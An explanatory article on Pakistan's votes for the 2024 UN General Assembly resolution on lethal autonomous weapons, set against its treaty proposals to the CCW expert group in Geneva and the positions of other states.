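# Pakistan's vote for the 2024 UN resolution on lethal autonomous weapons

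## What did the 2024 resolution do, and how did Pakistan vote?

On 2 December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 on lethal autonomous weapons systems by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Pakistan voted in favour, according to the roll call for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). It had also voted for the same text on 5 November in the Assembly's disarmament committee, where the count was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. The resolution set up two days of informal talks in New York but did not open the treaty negotiations that Pakistan has long asked for.

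Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A munition that circles over an area until its sensors pick out a vehicle to hit would fit that description, but a drone whose pilot chooses each target and fires would not. Campaigners call the weapons "killer robots", as in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). States have not agreed on a legal definition. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Secretary-General's summary of governments' views, covers their differing definitions in one part.

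Most of the diplomacy has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which Pakistan is a party. The CCW restricts particular kinds of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, through separate protocols that bind only the states that accept them. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the convention has discussed LAWS since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In the General Assembly, all 193 UN members have a seat and none has a veto, which explains much of the interest in moving the subject there. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants states to discuss it in a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none".

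Disarmament texts reach the Assembly through its First Committee, which also includes every member state. A government submits a draft, and if the committee approves it, the Assembly votes on it too, usually with much the same result. Austria submitted the draft on LAWS, A/C.1/79/L.77 (L.77), on 17 October 2024. After the Assembly's vote it became resolution 79/62, with 79 referring to the Assembly's seventy-ninth session. It was one of 72 First Committee texts that the Assembly adopted on 2 December, when it took nearly 200 recorded votes, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*.

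General Assembly resolutions like 79/62 do not bind states. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can recommend policies to governments, but it can give instructions only about the UN's own business, such as its budget, agenda and meetings. A legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or treaty protocol, obliges the states that join it. Pakistan's vote for 79/62 created no such obligation, so the country remained as free as before to develop or buy autonomous weapons.

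### What the Assembly decided

The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), has sixteen preambular paragraphs, which give the background and reasons, and twelve operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly wants or will do. The Assembly "decides" only three things: to hold open informal consultations in 2025, to hold them in New York over two days, and to put LAWS on the agenda of its next session. In the other nine operative paragraphs, it notes, welcomes, encourages, calls upon, invites or requests.

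Seven of the resolution's twelve operative paragraphs mention the GGE, which meets in Geneva. In the fourth operative paragraph, the Assembly calls on the group to fulfil its current mandate as soon as possible, "preferably by the end of 2025", and asks the parties to the CCW to spare no effort. The Assembly cannot order the group to act, because the GGE answers to the convention's parties, who set its mandate in 2023. Under that mandate, the group is to work out elements of an instrument by consensus, but not to negotiate a treaty, and the parties left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Assembly also encourages all UN members to join the convention or at least attend the group's meetings as observers, and invites the CCW's parties to take the Secretary-General's report into account.

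Operative paragraphs 7 to 11 set out the arrangements for the consultations in New York. The consultations were to consider the Secretary-General's report, including proposals in it that the GGE had not yet discussed in detail, in a way that supported the group's mandate. They were open to all member and observer states, international organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, and civil society, including scientists and industry. The Assembly invited the chair of the GGE to brief the participants. It asked the Secretary-General to provide support and, if possible, to hold the talks after a meeting of the group in Geneva. None of the paragraphs provides for a decision, an agreed document or a second round. Only the agenda item guaranteed that the Assembly would return to the matter, which it did with a further resolution in December 2025.

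Supporters of a treaty read this outcome differently. Human Rights Watch described it as a new forum under UN auspices and took the size of the vote as a reason to begin negotiating. Stop Killer Robots called the text "a modest approach" and thought its main sponsors had taken care to make it complement the GGE. Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reported regret that the final version allowed only two days and did not focus more explicitly on drafting international rules. The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt told the magazine that the expert group must start negotiating a binding instrument as soon as possible, but that other forums, such as the Assembly, were needed to build momentum. The modest reading fits the text better because a two-day meeting with no power to conclude anything is barely a forum, though it did give states outside the CCW a place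 to speak.

The resolution mentions a treaty only once, in its thirteenth preambular paragraph, where the Assembly notes the Secretary-General's repeated calls to urgently conclude negotiations on a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, "in line with a two-tier approach". A two-tier treaty would ban some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. "Noting" is about the weakest verb in UN drafting. By using it, the Assembly acknowledges the calls without taking a position on them. Governments can vote for such wording whether or not they want a treaty, and in November 2024 many of both kinds probably did.

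### The votes

The First Committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (2024), lists the sponsors and the full roll calls. Austria submitted L.77 with fifteen other states, including Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and Sri Lanka, and twelve more sponsors joined later. Pakistan was not one of the 28. It submitted three drafts of its own in the same session, on regional disarmament, regional arms control and confidence-building, so its absence from the list was hardly a matter of habit. But most of the states that voted for L.77, like Pakistan, did not sponsor it, so little can be inferred from that absence.

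Before a vote on a whole text, a delegation may ask for a separate vote on any paragraph, which stays if the majority votes yes. This lets a government support a resolution while recording that it dislikes part of it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), Russia and Israel requested the votes on L.77. The committee voted separately on 19 of the draft's 28 paragraphs, ten preambular and nine operative, and kept all 19. No delegation requested a separate vote on operative paragraphs 3, 4 and 5, which deal with the CCW and the work of the GGE.

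Pakistan voted yes in all 19 votes on individual paragraphs and then on the resolution as a whole. The table compares its votes on five of the paragraphs with those of four other military powers. The tallies, from the same committee report, show votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Paragraph of L.77 | Tally | Pakistan | India | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
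| Preambular 2: international law applies to autonomous weapons | 142-1-11 | Yes | No | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| Preambular 4: concern about an arms race and other risks to security | 144-1-11 | Yes | No | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| Preambular 13: the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | 135-2-19 | Yes | Yes | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| Operative 7: informal consultations in 2025 | 133-3-19 | Yes | Abstained | Yes | Abstained | No |
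| Operative 12: LAWS on the next session's agenda | 144-2-9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Abstained | No |
| Whole text | 161-3-13 | Yes | Abstained | Yes | Abstained | No |

Opposition was concentrated on the paragraphs about the New York talks and the one mentioning a treaty. Operative paragraph 9, which set the place and the two days for the talks, had the narrowest result, 131 to 4 with 20 abstentions. The other four paragraphs about the talks and preambular paragraph 13, which mentions a treaty, each received between 133 and 135 yes votes, while every other contested paragraph received at least 142. Much of the gap between the 135 yes votes for paragraph 13 and the 161 for the whole text comes from delegations that took no part in the paragraph votes. Only 156 delegations voted on paragraph 13, compared with 177 on the whole text.

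Russia was the most consistent opponent. It voted against ten of the 19 paragraphs, including everything on the consultations, and abstained on the other nine. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the delegation strongly disagreed with those ten paragraphs and called the draft's purpose unacceptable. Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in voting against the whole text. China abstained on every paragraph and on the whole text. The other countries that abstained on the whole text were a mixed group: India, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. Poland also voted with Russia and Belarus against the New York talks.

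India, the natural comparison for Pakistan, abstained on the resolution as a whole, but its votes on individual parts were mixed. It cast the only vote against each of the paragraphs on international law and an arms race, and it abstained on holding the consultations and on their place and length. Yet it voted to keep the reference to the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty and to put LAWS back on the agenda in 2025. The United States, by contrast, supported the talks and the resolution as a whole, and abstained only on paragraph 13.

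One can infer little from Pakistan's yes vote on paragraph 13 alone. The vote is consistent with Pakistan's call for a binding treaty, but India voted the same way and then declined to support the resolution. France, the United Kingdom and Bangladesh also voted yes on all 19 paragraphs, so doing so was fairly common. Evidence that Pakistan supports a treaty has to come from its own proposals.

Pakistan's vote for the New York talks is more informative, because it could easily have abstained. Canada, Czechia, Fiji, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea all abstained on operative paragraph 7 and then voted for the whole text. Doing the same would have let Pakistan register a preference for Geneva and doubt about New York while still supporting the resolution. Pakistan also voted to keep preambular paragraph 15, in which the Assembly reaffirmed its own role in international peace and security.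 Reaching Critical Will lists Pakistan among the delegations that explained their votes, so any reservation it had went into its statement rather than its votes.

Pakistan does not routinely vote for disarmament texts. The same committee report lists Pakistan and Iran as the only two states that voted against a draft decision on a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. On a draft about help for the victims of nuclear testing, the committee held seven paragraph votes, and Pakistan abstained on all seven and on the draft as a whole. Pakistan knows how to use the procedure, so its twenty yes votes on LAWS look like a choice, though perhaps an easy one, given how little the text required.

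On 2 December, the Assembly voted separately on the same 19 paragraphs and again kept them all before adopting the whole resolution. The published roll call shows that Pakistan and the United States voted for the resolution as a whole, Russia voted against it, and India and China abstained. There is less evidence this time of how Pakistan voted on the individual paragraphs, because Reaching Critical Will gives only totals without names. Preambular paragraph 13 passed by 138 votes to 1 with 20 abstentions, and operative paragraph 7 by 136 to 2, also with 20 abstentions.

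Those totals give no sign that Pakistan changed its position. Compared with November, yes votes rose on 18 of the 19 paragraphs and stayed level on the other, and votes against did not rise on any. Nobody voted against six of the paragraphs, so Pakistan cannot have done so. But abstentions rose slightly on several paragraphs, including all five on the New York talks, and the totals don't show which governments changed their votes. Pakistan therefore certainly supported every contested paragraph in the committee and probably did so in the Assembly, where only its vote for the whole text is firmly established.

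## What treaty has Pakistan asked for, and since when?

Pakistan asked for a ban on autonomous weapons in May 2013, more than eleven years before it voted for resolution 79/62. In March 2023, Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) instead set out elements of a CCW protocol that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. It is hard to tell how much Pakistan gave up between those dates, because the proposal depends on the phrase "human control over the decision to use force", which Pakistan left undefined.

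### The call for a ban

Pakistan made the 2013 request in a debate at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had written a report on "lethal autonomous robotics", his term for what diplomats now call LAWS. He recommended national moratoria on the weapons and a high-level panel to study them. About two dozen states responded on 30 May. *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (Wareham, 2013) contains transcripts of their speeches, made from the UN's video. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and so had an interest in finding support for a ban, but the transcripts support her account.

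Pakistan's delegate, Mariam Aftab, spoke of "a need to move beyond national moratoria" and said the international community "should consider a ban on the use of lethal autonomous robotics". Wareham names no other state that supported a ban that day, but UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Dialogue on Extrajudicial and Summary Executions* (2013) mentions several delegations that did. Pakistan supported the ban on its own behalf. When it spoke for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a bloc of 56 states, it called the subject extremely important but did not ask for a prohibition, according to UN Geneva's summary.

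Campaigners are therefore right about 2013, but Aftab's words were milder than some reports of them. UN Geneva's summary has Pakistan recommending an outright prohibition, and The Express Tribune's *UN human rights expert demands freeze on robot weapons* quotes her as asking for a "complete ban". In the transcript, she asks states only to consider a ban, and only on use. The reporters may have worked from her written text, since Wareham notes that Aftab departed from it at least once, when she dropped a reference to developing countries "who may not have access to this technology". She also wanted restrictions at the earliest possible stage of development, so Pakistan did not want states to be free to build and stockpile the weapons.

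Pakistan's wording soon became stronger. In New York in 2014, its ambassador called for the further development and use of lethal autonomous weapons to be "pre-emptively banned", according to The Express Tribune's *Terminators coming* (2014). Pakistan repeated the demand there, apparently in 2017. Both times it also asked states already developing such weapons to stop production immediately. It made that request again in 2018, according to Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan calls for moratorium on production of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018).

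Meanwhile the subject had moved to the CCW. A Pakistani ambassador, Tehmina Janjua, presided over the convention's Fifth Review Conference in Geneva in December 2016. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records her presidency and the decision to set up the GGE, which was to meet for ten days in 2017 under an Indian chair, Amandeep Singh Gill. *Pakistan's Ambassador Tehmina Janjua chairs successful CCW Review Conference*, from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, adds that Janjua was the first woman, and the first representative of a developing country, to preside over a CCW review conference.

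Her presidency is weak evidence of Pakistan's position on a ban, because the parties took the decision together and told the group only to meet and report, not to draft anything. But it shows that Pakistan had put effort into the convention. The parties later chose another Pakistani diplomat, Khalil Hashmi, to chair their 2019 annual meeting, as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan's envoy elected to head UN convention on conventional weapons* reported.

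### The 2023 proposal

Pakistan submitted its proposal to the GGE for the 2023 sessions, and the revised text is dated 8 March. Pakistan argues for a treaty in most of the text's 31 paragraphs. The elements of the treaty fill about a page, and Pakistan expected that a technical annex might have to follow.

The proposal has no formal definition of LAWS. Pakistan calls them "a capability category" rather than one or two types of weapon. The category covers any weapon with autonomy in its critical functions, specifically in selecting and engaging targets, regardless of its size, its warhead or whether it flies. This is wide enough that it would seem to include the ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot air defence systems. The American delegate had pointed out in the 2013 debate that both had for decades been able to run in an autonomous mode under human supervision. The proposal's effect on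 a weapon therefore depends largely on whether the weapon is classed as prohibited or regulated.

Pakistan would prohibit the development, deployment and use, in all circumstances, of autonomous weapons that fit any of six descriptions. Four come from existing humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in armed conflict: weapons that cannot distinguish civilians or wounded soldiers from combatants, that cause unnecessary suffering, that cannot take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, or that cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. The other two go beyond existing law. One covers weapons that lack "human control over the decision to use force", and the other covers weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, understand and explain. A machine that proved better than soldiers at telling combatants from civilians would still be illegal if no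 human controlled the decision to fire. The list of prohibited activities does not mention production, stockpiling or transfer, so it is unclear whether a state that joined could store or sell a prohibited weapon.

Weapons under human control would be lawful if they met certain conditions. They must not be able to change their targeting parameters, or the situation in which they operate, without explicit human approval. They may target only "objects which are military objectives by nature", such as tanks or warships. Their designers must limit how long and over what area the weapons operate, make their choice of targets transparent and predictable, and ensure that they work only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A human must be able to interrupt them at every stage.

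Some of these conditions are stricter than any that armies accept for ordinary weapons. Read literally, the rule about civilians would bar a Patriot battery from defending a city in autonomous mode. Pakistan probably did not intend that, and negotiators would presumably have to soften the clause.

Pakistan puts "human control" in quotation marks but doesn't explain what counts as control. Before it sets out the treaty elements, it argues that a weapon breaks humanitarian law if its critical functions, selecting and engaging targets, are outside human control. This suggests that a person must approve each attack. But then there would be little need for the proposed rule to keep the machine from altering its own targeting parameters. That rule makes more sense if a person can exercise control in advance, by choosing the type of target, the area and the time, and by keeping the power to call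 the weapon off.

Pakistan wants a protocol under the CCW. It points out that two existing protocols each ban a kind of weapon altogether, while others regulate weapons. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have agreed to be bound by it. Pakistan also calls provisions on compliance and verification "key ingredients" of binding rules, yet its elements include no inspection system. The elements keep the humans in control of a weapon accountable for its use, under the law on state responsibility, and require states to create mechanisms for oversight and redress, which could be international, national or both.

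### A munition that picks its own target

To see how the clauses would work, suppose a loitering munition has a camera and software trained to recognise tanks. A soldier launches it towards a valley, where it circles for up to an hour. If it detects something that looks like a tank, it dives at the target without anyone approving the strike.

Read strictly, the clause on human control prohibits this munition because nobody approved the attack on that particular tank. No state in the treaty could use the weapon or even develop it. A version that sent the operator a picture and waited for approval would be allowed if it met the conditions.

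On the looser reading, if the soldier could still call the munition off, he exercised control by choosing tanks, the valley and the hour. The munition would then be a regulated weapon. Its software would be allowed to look for tanks, because they are military objectives by nature. It could not look for lorries, because a civilian lorry that the enemy has taken over to carry shells becomes a military objective only through its use. It could not target soldiers either, because the clause allows only objects as targets. Support for these limits has continued since the 2023 debate. For the GGE's final session, the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, recommended restricting targets to military objectives by nature and banning autonomous weapons that target people directly.

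The munition would also have to meet the other conditions. Using it in a valley with even one farmhouse would break the rule on civilians. If the enemy jammed the radio link, the soldier could no longer interrupt the attack, and jamming is a large part of the reason for building a munition that needs no operator. If its makers could not explain why the software sometimes mistook a tractor for a tank, the prohibition on unpredictable weapons might also apply, whoever controlled it. So even the looser reading allows this munition only in places like open desert or the sea, and only with a working link.

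### From a ban to two tiers

Pakistan's public position moved from a ban to a two-tier approach between late 2022 and March 2023. APP's *Pakistan pushes for talks for regulating autonomous weapons systems*, a dispatch of 25 October that appears to date from 2022, reports that Pakistan was still urging negotiations on an instrument "aimed at prohibiting" LAWS. Its March 2023 proposal combines prohibitions with regulations and drops the demand for an immediate moratorium. Later that year, apparently in October, Pakistan described the protocol it wanted in the same terms in New York. Its position may have changed earlier, during the Geneva talks, where positions tend to develop before they appear in formal proposals.

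Pakistan's proposal brought it into line with other states that supported a treaty. *Areas of Alignment* (2021), a study by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, looked at the proposals that governments made to the GGE in September 2020. It found that the states that favoured new law already generally wanted a combination of prohibitions and regulations, and often wanted to prohibit weapons without meaningful human control.

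Whether this was a retreat depends on what human control means. If a person must approve each attack, then every weapon that attacks without approval remains banned, as Pakistan had always wanted, and the regulations also cover weapons the old ban would have left out. If a human only has to set limits within which a machine may choose its own targets, Pakistan has made a real concession, since it would now allow some machines to do this. Its diplomats do not seem to have seen the proposal as a retreat. Business Recorder's *Failure to evolve legal instruments on LAWS may lead to arms race* reports that a foreign ministry official presented it at a seminar where Hashmi, by then ambassador in Geneva, said his mission had been working to promote a ban for years.

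Pakistan also had a practical reason to change. Aftab's model in 2013 was the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which bans laser weapons whose specific purpose is to cause blindness. That ban works because the purpose is narrow and fairly easy to recognise. A similar single ban on LAWS is much harder to write if, as Pakistan says, they are a capability found in many kinds of weapon and in varying degrees. A software update could turn a permitted munition into a banned one without changing how it looks.

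### Is existing law enough?

Pakistan bases its legal case on the idea that humanitarian law was written for people to apply. A commander has to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, or call off an attack when the situation changes. Pakistan holds that no machine can take over these judgements, however sophisticated it becomes. Pakistan adds in its proposal that machine learning introduces biased data and unpredictable behaviour, and that the speed of these weapons makes them even less predictable. Saif ul Haq, a researcher at an Islamabad think tank, makes the related argument in Defense Talks' *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* that humanitarian law limits weapons by their effects, so it is less able to limit a weapon whose effects nobody can forecast.

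The British delegate disagreed at the 2013 debate, saying that existing international law was "sufficient to regulate the use of such systems" and that Britain had no plans to support a ban. The United States was less blunt, but stressed that it applied the law of war to all new weapons and had a stringent review process for certain new autonomous ones. Both positions rest on the argument that the rules on protecting civilians apply to every weapon. An army may not use a weapon that it cannot use within those rules, and a legal review before the weapon enters service should reveal the problem. Pakistan does not object to reviews themselves, and the conference over which Janjua presided resolved to urge all states to carry them out.

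Pakistan replies that reviews are "useful but not sufficient", because each government would judge its own weapons by its own standards and outsiders could not check the result. It does not want the GGE to legitimize national measures that nobody can verify. It also thinks voluntary confidence-building measures can supplement binding rules but not replace them.

This reply is better than the argument it supports. If a weapon outside human control already breaks humanitarian law, as Pakistan maintains, an opponent can fairly ask what a new treaty would add. Pakistan would have to answer that governments disagree about what the law requires, and that a protocol would settle the disagreement for those that joined. It comes close to saying so when it asks the GGE to "explicitly outlaw" weapons that cannot comply. The blinding laser protocol gives Pakistan's case some support, since the parties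 to the CCW noted in 2016 that there had been no confirmed use of such weapons. But few armies needed blinding lasers, and the same can't be said of autonomous weapons.

The ethical case is older and more uneven. In 2013 Aftab argued that when one side risks only money and none of its soldiers, the result "is no longer war but one-sided killing". She also feared that cheaper wars would be more frequent and that developing countries would suffer most. These are serious objections, but they apply equally to drones with human pilots, which the British delegate distinguished from autonomous weapons. Pakistan later objected to autonomy itself, saying it is unethical for any weapon to delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. This also offers an answer to Heyns's suggestion that such weapons might sometimes save lives by being more precise, since greater precision would not put a person in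 charge of the decision, but it will not satisfy someone who cares mainly about the number of civilians killed.

For the GGE's 2024 sessions, Pakistan submitted a new paper on the elements of a legal instrument. Ten governments, including the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan, submitted draft articles containing prohibitions and regulations "on the basis of international humanitarian law". Both documents appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024). Britain, which had earlier rejected a ban, was now co-sponsoring prohibitions, though it regarded the law they were based on as already in force. Four of the ten governments, Poland and the three Baltic states, later abstained on L.77.

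Saif ul Haq's article seems to describe Pakistan's 2024 paper. By his account, Pakistan kept the two tiers and characterised LAWS in more detail. A weapon would count as a LAWS if its design and capability allowed it to use lethal force without human intervention, whatever its owner intended. He writes that Pakistan now wanted the regulated weapons kept away from densely populated centres. If he paraphrased this accurately, the demand is more workable than the 2023 rule that no civilians be present at all.

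The GGE's open-ended mandate accommodated both camps, but progress was slow. Three updates of the group's draft, dated 27, 28 and 30 August, dealt with how to characterise LAWS. Another update followed on 8 November, three days after Pakistan voted for L.77 in New York.

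## Why did Pakistan back talks in New York when it prefers Geneva?

Pakistan told the First Committee both before and after it voted for L.77 that it wanted the GGE to keep working in Geneva and to produce a protocol. Two days of talks in New York did not interfere with that work and put some pressure on the few governments that were holding the group back. This explanation relies on Pakistan's statements from other years, because the UN's press summaries omit the reasons it gave when it voted.

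### The veto in Geneva and the majority in New York

The CCW has 128 parties, including Russia, the United States, China, India, Israel and Pakistan. A protocol that all of them accepted would cover most of the armies likely to use autonomous weapons. But the GGE's reports, its mandate and any new protocol all require consensus. A single government that opposes a treaty can therefore let the Geneva talks run for years and then block any proposal to negotiate one.

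In 2021 Pakistan told the First Committee it was "critical" for the convention's Sixth Review Conference to establish a "robust, forward looking and comprehensive process" on LAWS. The parties hold these conferences about every five years to set the convention's future work. When they met that December, Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any advance towards binding rules, as The Japan Times (2021) reported, and the conference ended without progress.

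The General Assembly can bypass such objections. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement on the Arms Trade Treaty at the negotiating conference, but the Assembly adopted it by a vote a few days later. Ten years later, Cuba was still complaining to the First Committee of a "premature vote" on an unfinished text (United Nations, *First Committee 28th meeting*, 2023).

However, Russia and India could each ignore a treaty on LAWS that the Assembly adopted over their objections, because outvoting a state does not bind it. Most states have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, for example, which its supporters negotiated outside the CCW, but India and Pakistan have not. Both remain under a weaker CCW protocol that restricts mines. India (2024) defended that protocol in the First Committee because it takes account of states' "legitimate defense requirements", especially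 those of states with long borders. Supporters of the ban would answer that it made mines disreputable even among armies that kept them. India does observe a moratorium on exporting mines, though it is hard to say how much the treaty influenced that policy.

### The objections from Russia and India

Russia suspected that the sponsors of L.77 wanted to start "a parallel discussion track" and so undermine the GGE. In its explanation of vote, published by the Russian Foreign Ministry, it saw no "added value" in two more days of talks because the GGE already covered the legal, technical and military questions. It argued that the group included all the key states working on the technology and balanced humanitarian concerns against countries' legitimate defence interests, and that states outside the convention were free to attend.

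At least 65 UN members are outside the CCW and can attend its Geneva talks only as observers, so they cannot block a decision there as Russia can. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the New York talks as the first to include all states. Still, Russia had some grounds for its suspicion of the New York talks, since a diplomat from Austria, the resolution's main sponsor, had openly looked to the Assembly to build momentum.

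Russia's case for Geneva is hard to separate from its opposition to a treaty. In the same statement it said that existing law fully covers LAWS and needs no updating, that such weapons could make fewer errors than human operators, and that it opposed "artificial prohibitions" and deadlines. In November 2023 its delegate had more bluntly opposed "any international legally binding instrument" on the subject, according to the United Nations record. A government with that view has good reason to prefer a forum where it can block decisions. Russia also complained, fairly, that the draft switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems".

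India gave a shorter and milder explanation. It called the CCW the appropriate forum and said that parallel processes would duplicate effort and resources, so it abstained on the paragraphs about whether and where to hold the talks. It voted against the paragraph on an arms race because it thought the text introduced "contentious concepts" on which states did not agree. It opposed the paragraph on international law because it considered human rights law and international criminal law outside the First Committee's remit. India wanted the GGE to reach common understandings first, particularly on definitions, but did not reject a treaty in this statement. Reaching those understandings first may be sensible preparation, but after seven years of talks it could also delay a treaty indefinitely.

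The United States showed that a state could prefer Geneva and still vote for L.77. In the 2023 debate, it called the CCW "a uniquely appropriate forum", did not support a parallel process, and thought it was too early to negotiate a binding treaty. A year later, it voted for the New York talks. Pakistan's vote therefore doesn't show that it had changed its mind about Geneva.

### What Pakistan told the First Committee

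Like Russia and India, Pakistan values the CCW for seeking a balance between humanitarian considerations and states' legitimate security interests. In 2023 Pakistan attributed the convention's success to this "delicate balance". But Pakistan wants the convention to produce a protocol with prohibitions, while Russia wants no new law at all.

For years Pakistan looked to the convention's review conferences for progress on autonomous weapons. In October 2016, it apparently told the First Committee that the upcoming Fifth Review Conference was "an excellent opportunity". That conference set up the GGE, but the next one, in 2021, disappointed those who wanted a treaty.

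Khalil Hashmi, Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, told the First Committee that "a handful of states", which he did not name, continued to stall progress and openly opposed any new international rules on these weapons. He called on them to let negotiations begin. The speech, which APP reported, was probably in October 2022, since Hashmi described LAWS as "a capability category", a phrase that reappears in Pakistan's proposal of March 2023. As APP reported it, he objected to how those governments behaved and did not ask to change the consensus rule or take the subject out of Geneva.

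In autumn 2023 a group of countries submitted the first General Assembly resolution on LAWS. Pakistan mentioned the draft in its speech without praising or criticising it. It said that discussions on LAWS should continue in the GGE, "with an aim to develop international rules through a new Protocol", and that other disarmament bodies should play a complementary role on the broader issue of military AI and avoid duplication. Pakistan had already submitted a paper on military AI to the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states that, like the GGE, meets in Geneva and works by consensus.

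Taken strictly, this division of labour leaves no place for talks on LAWS in New York, because the GGE would deal with LAWS and other bodies with the rest of military AI. But Pakistan was less strict in its statement on conventional weapons that year, where it observed that the CCW discussions "pivot on IHL" (international humanitarian law) and said that other aspects of autonomous weapons needed attention too. It seems to have had in mind the effects it described in its speeches, where it warned that military AI without human control could raise nuclear risks, cause miscalculation and make states quicker to use force.

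L.77 dealt with some of these problems. Its paragraph on an arms race, which India opposed, also expressed concern about miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. The New York consultations were open to proposals the GGE had not discussed in detail, so they could cover issues that Pakistan thought were being neglected in Geneva. Pakistan therefore had a reason to support the consultations even if it wanted the treaty itself to come from the CCW.

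Pakistan most likely voted for the 2023 resolution, which would fit this reading, but its vote is not fully documented. The First Committee approved the draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), and it became resolution 78/241 that December. Pakistan was not among the five opponents, who included India and Russia, and few states abstained. That resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Supporting L.77 a year later was a slightly bigger step because it meant holding talks outside Geneva.

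Pakistan explained its vote on L.77 at the time, but the UN's press summaries of 5 and 6 November don't include the explanation. The 5 November summary, *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*, covers the vote itself. The 6 November summary, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, quotes a Pakistani speaker only on developing countries' access to technology. It therefore remains unclear what reasons Pakistan gave for this vote and whether it attached any reservation. Its speeches from other years can't answer either question.

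Pakistan's vote on another draft suggests that it did not routinely support new talks. On the day it voted for L.77, it abstained on a draft creating a UN working group on an arms race in outer space, according to the United Nations summary. That draft passed by 168 votes to 2, with nine abstentions. The comparison is limited because the space group was a much larger undertaking, due to run until 2028 and recommend measures.

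### After the New York talks

Pakistan's position had not changed five months after the May 2025 consultations. In its October statement on conventional weapons, Pakistan (2025) asked for the CCW's work on LAWS to continue towards "a new Protocol containing prohibitions and regulations". It made a second statement at that session, on military AI, cited here as Pakistan (2024) because the date on its cover is misprinted. There it supported using several forums, with roles for the General Assembly, the CCW and other bodies, but it still wanted the treaty on LAWS to be negotiated in Geneva.

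In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/57, which was closer to Pakistan's position than L.77 had been. It called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots. The Assembly's majority was now pressing for negotiations in the forum Pakistan preferred, which made the resolution easier for some doubters to accept. India (2025), for example, voted for the draft in the First Committee and acknowledged the sponsors' efforts to accommodate its concerns, but still called the CCW the appropriate forum.

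The Assembly adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. Twice as many states opposed it as had opposed L.77, but fewer than half as many abstained. The published totals do not name the states. Pakistan very probably voted in favour, since only thirteen states voted no or abstained and the text called for much of what Pakistan wanted. Pakistan is not on the 2024 list of delegations that explained their votes, but it may still have done so, because the list also omits Russia, which certainly did.

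Talks in Geneva remained slow. Just after the 2024 vote, Stop Killer Robots complained that the CCW "cannot even agree on its own Rules of Procedure". The GGE's mandate was about to run out when the convention held its annual meeting in November 2025. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. Delegations skipped the general debate and adopted a report that set two more weeks of GGE sessions for 2026, followed by a review conference that November.

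To save time, the chair planned to go straight to the text at the March session and urged delegations beforehand not to introduce new ideas, according to Reaching Critical Will. Some participants were already complaining that the draft had lost agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation, which the report does not name, wanted to prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that do not allow meaningful human control. Pakistan had proposed both prohibitions in 2023, so it stood to lose from a text that dropped predictability.

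The group finished on time. It adopted its final report, including a set of elements of an instrument, by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of its chair speaking to delegates preparing for the review conference. At the group's last session, Türkiye, which had abstained on L.77, called the elements "a solid basis" for work under a future mandate, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia, as a party, could have blocked the report, but it gave up little by letting it through because the elements committed nobody to a treaty.

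Support for negotiations had grown meanwhile. In September 2025, 42 states told the GGE that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft. By August 2026 the number had passed 70, including 66 parties to the CCW, just over half the convention's membership, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Stop Killer Robots also pointed out that even some governments with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons backed a joint call that Brazil put to the CCW's parties.

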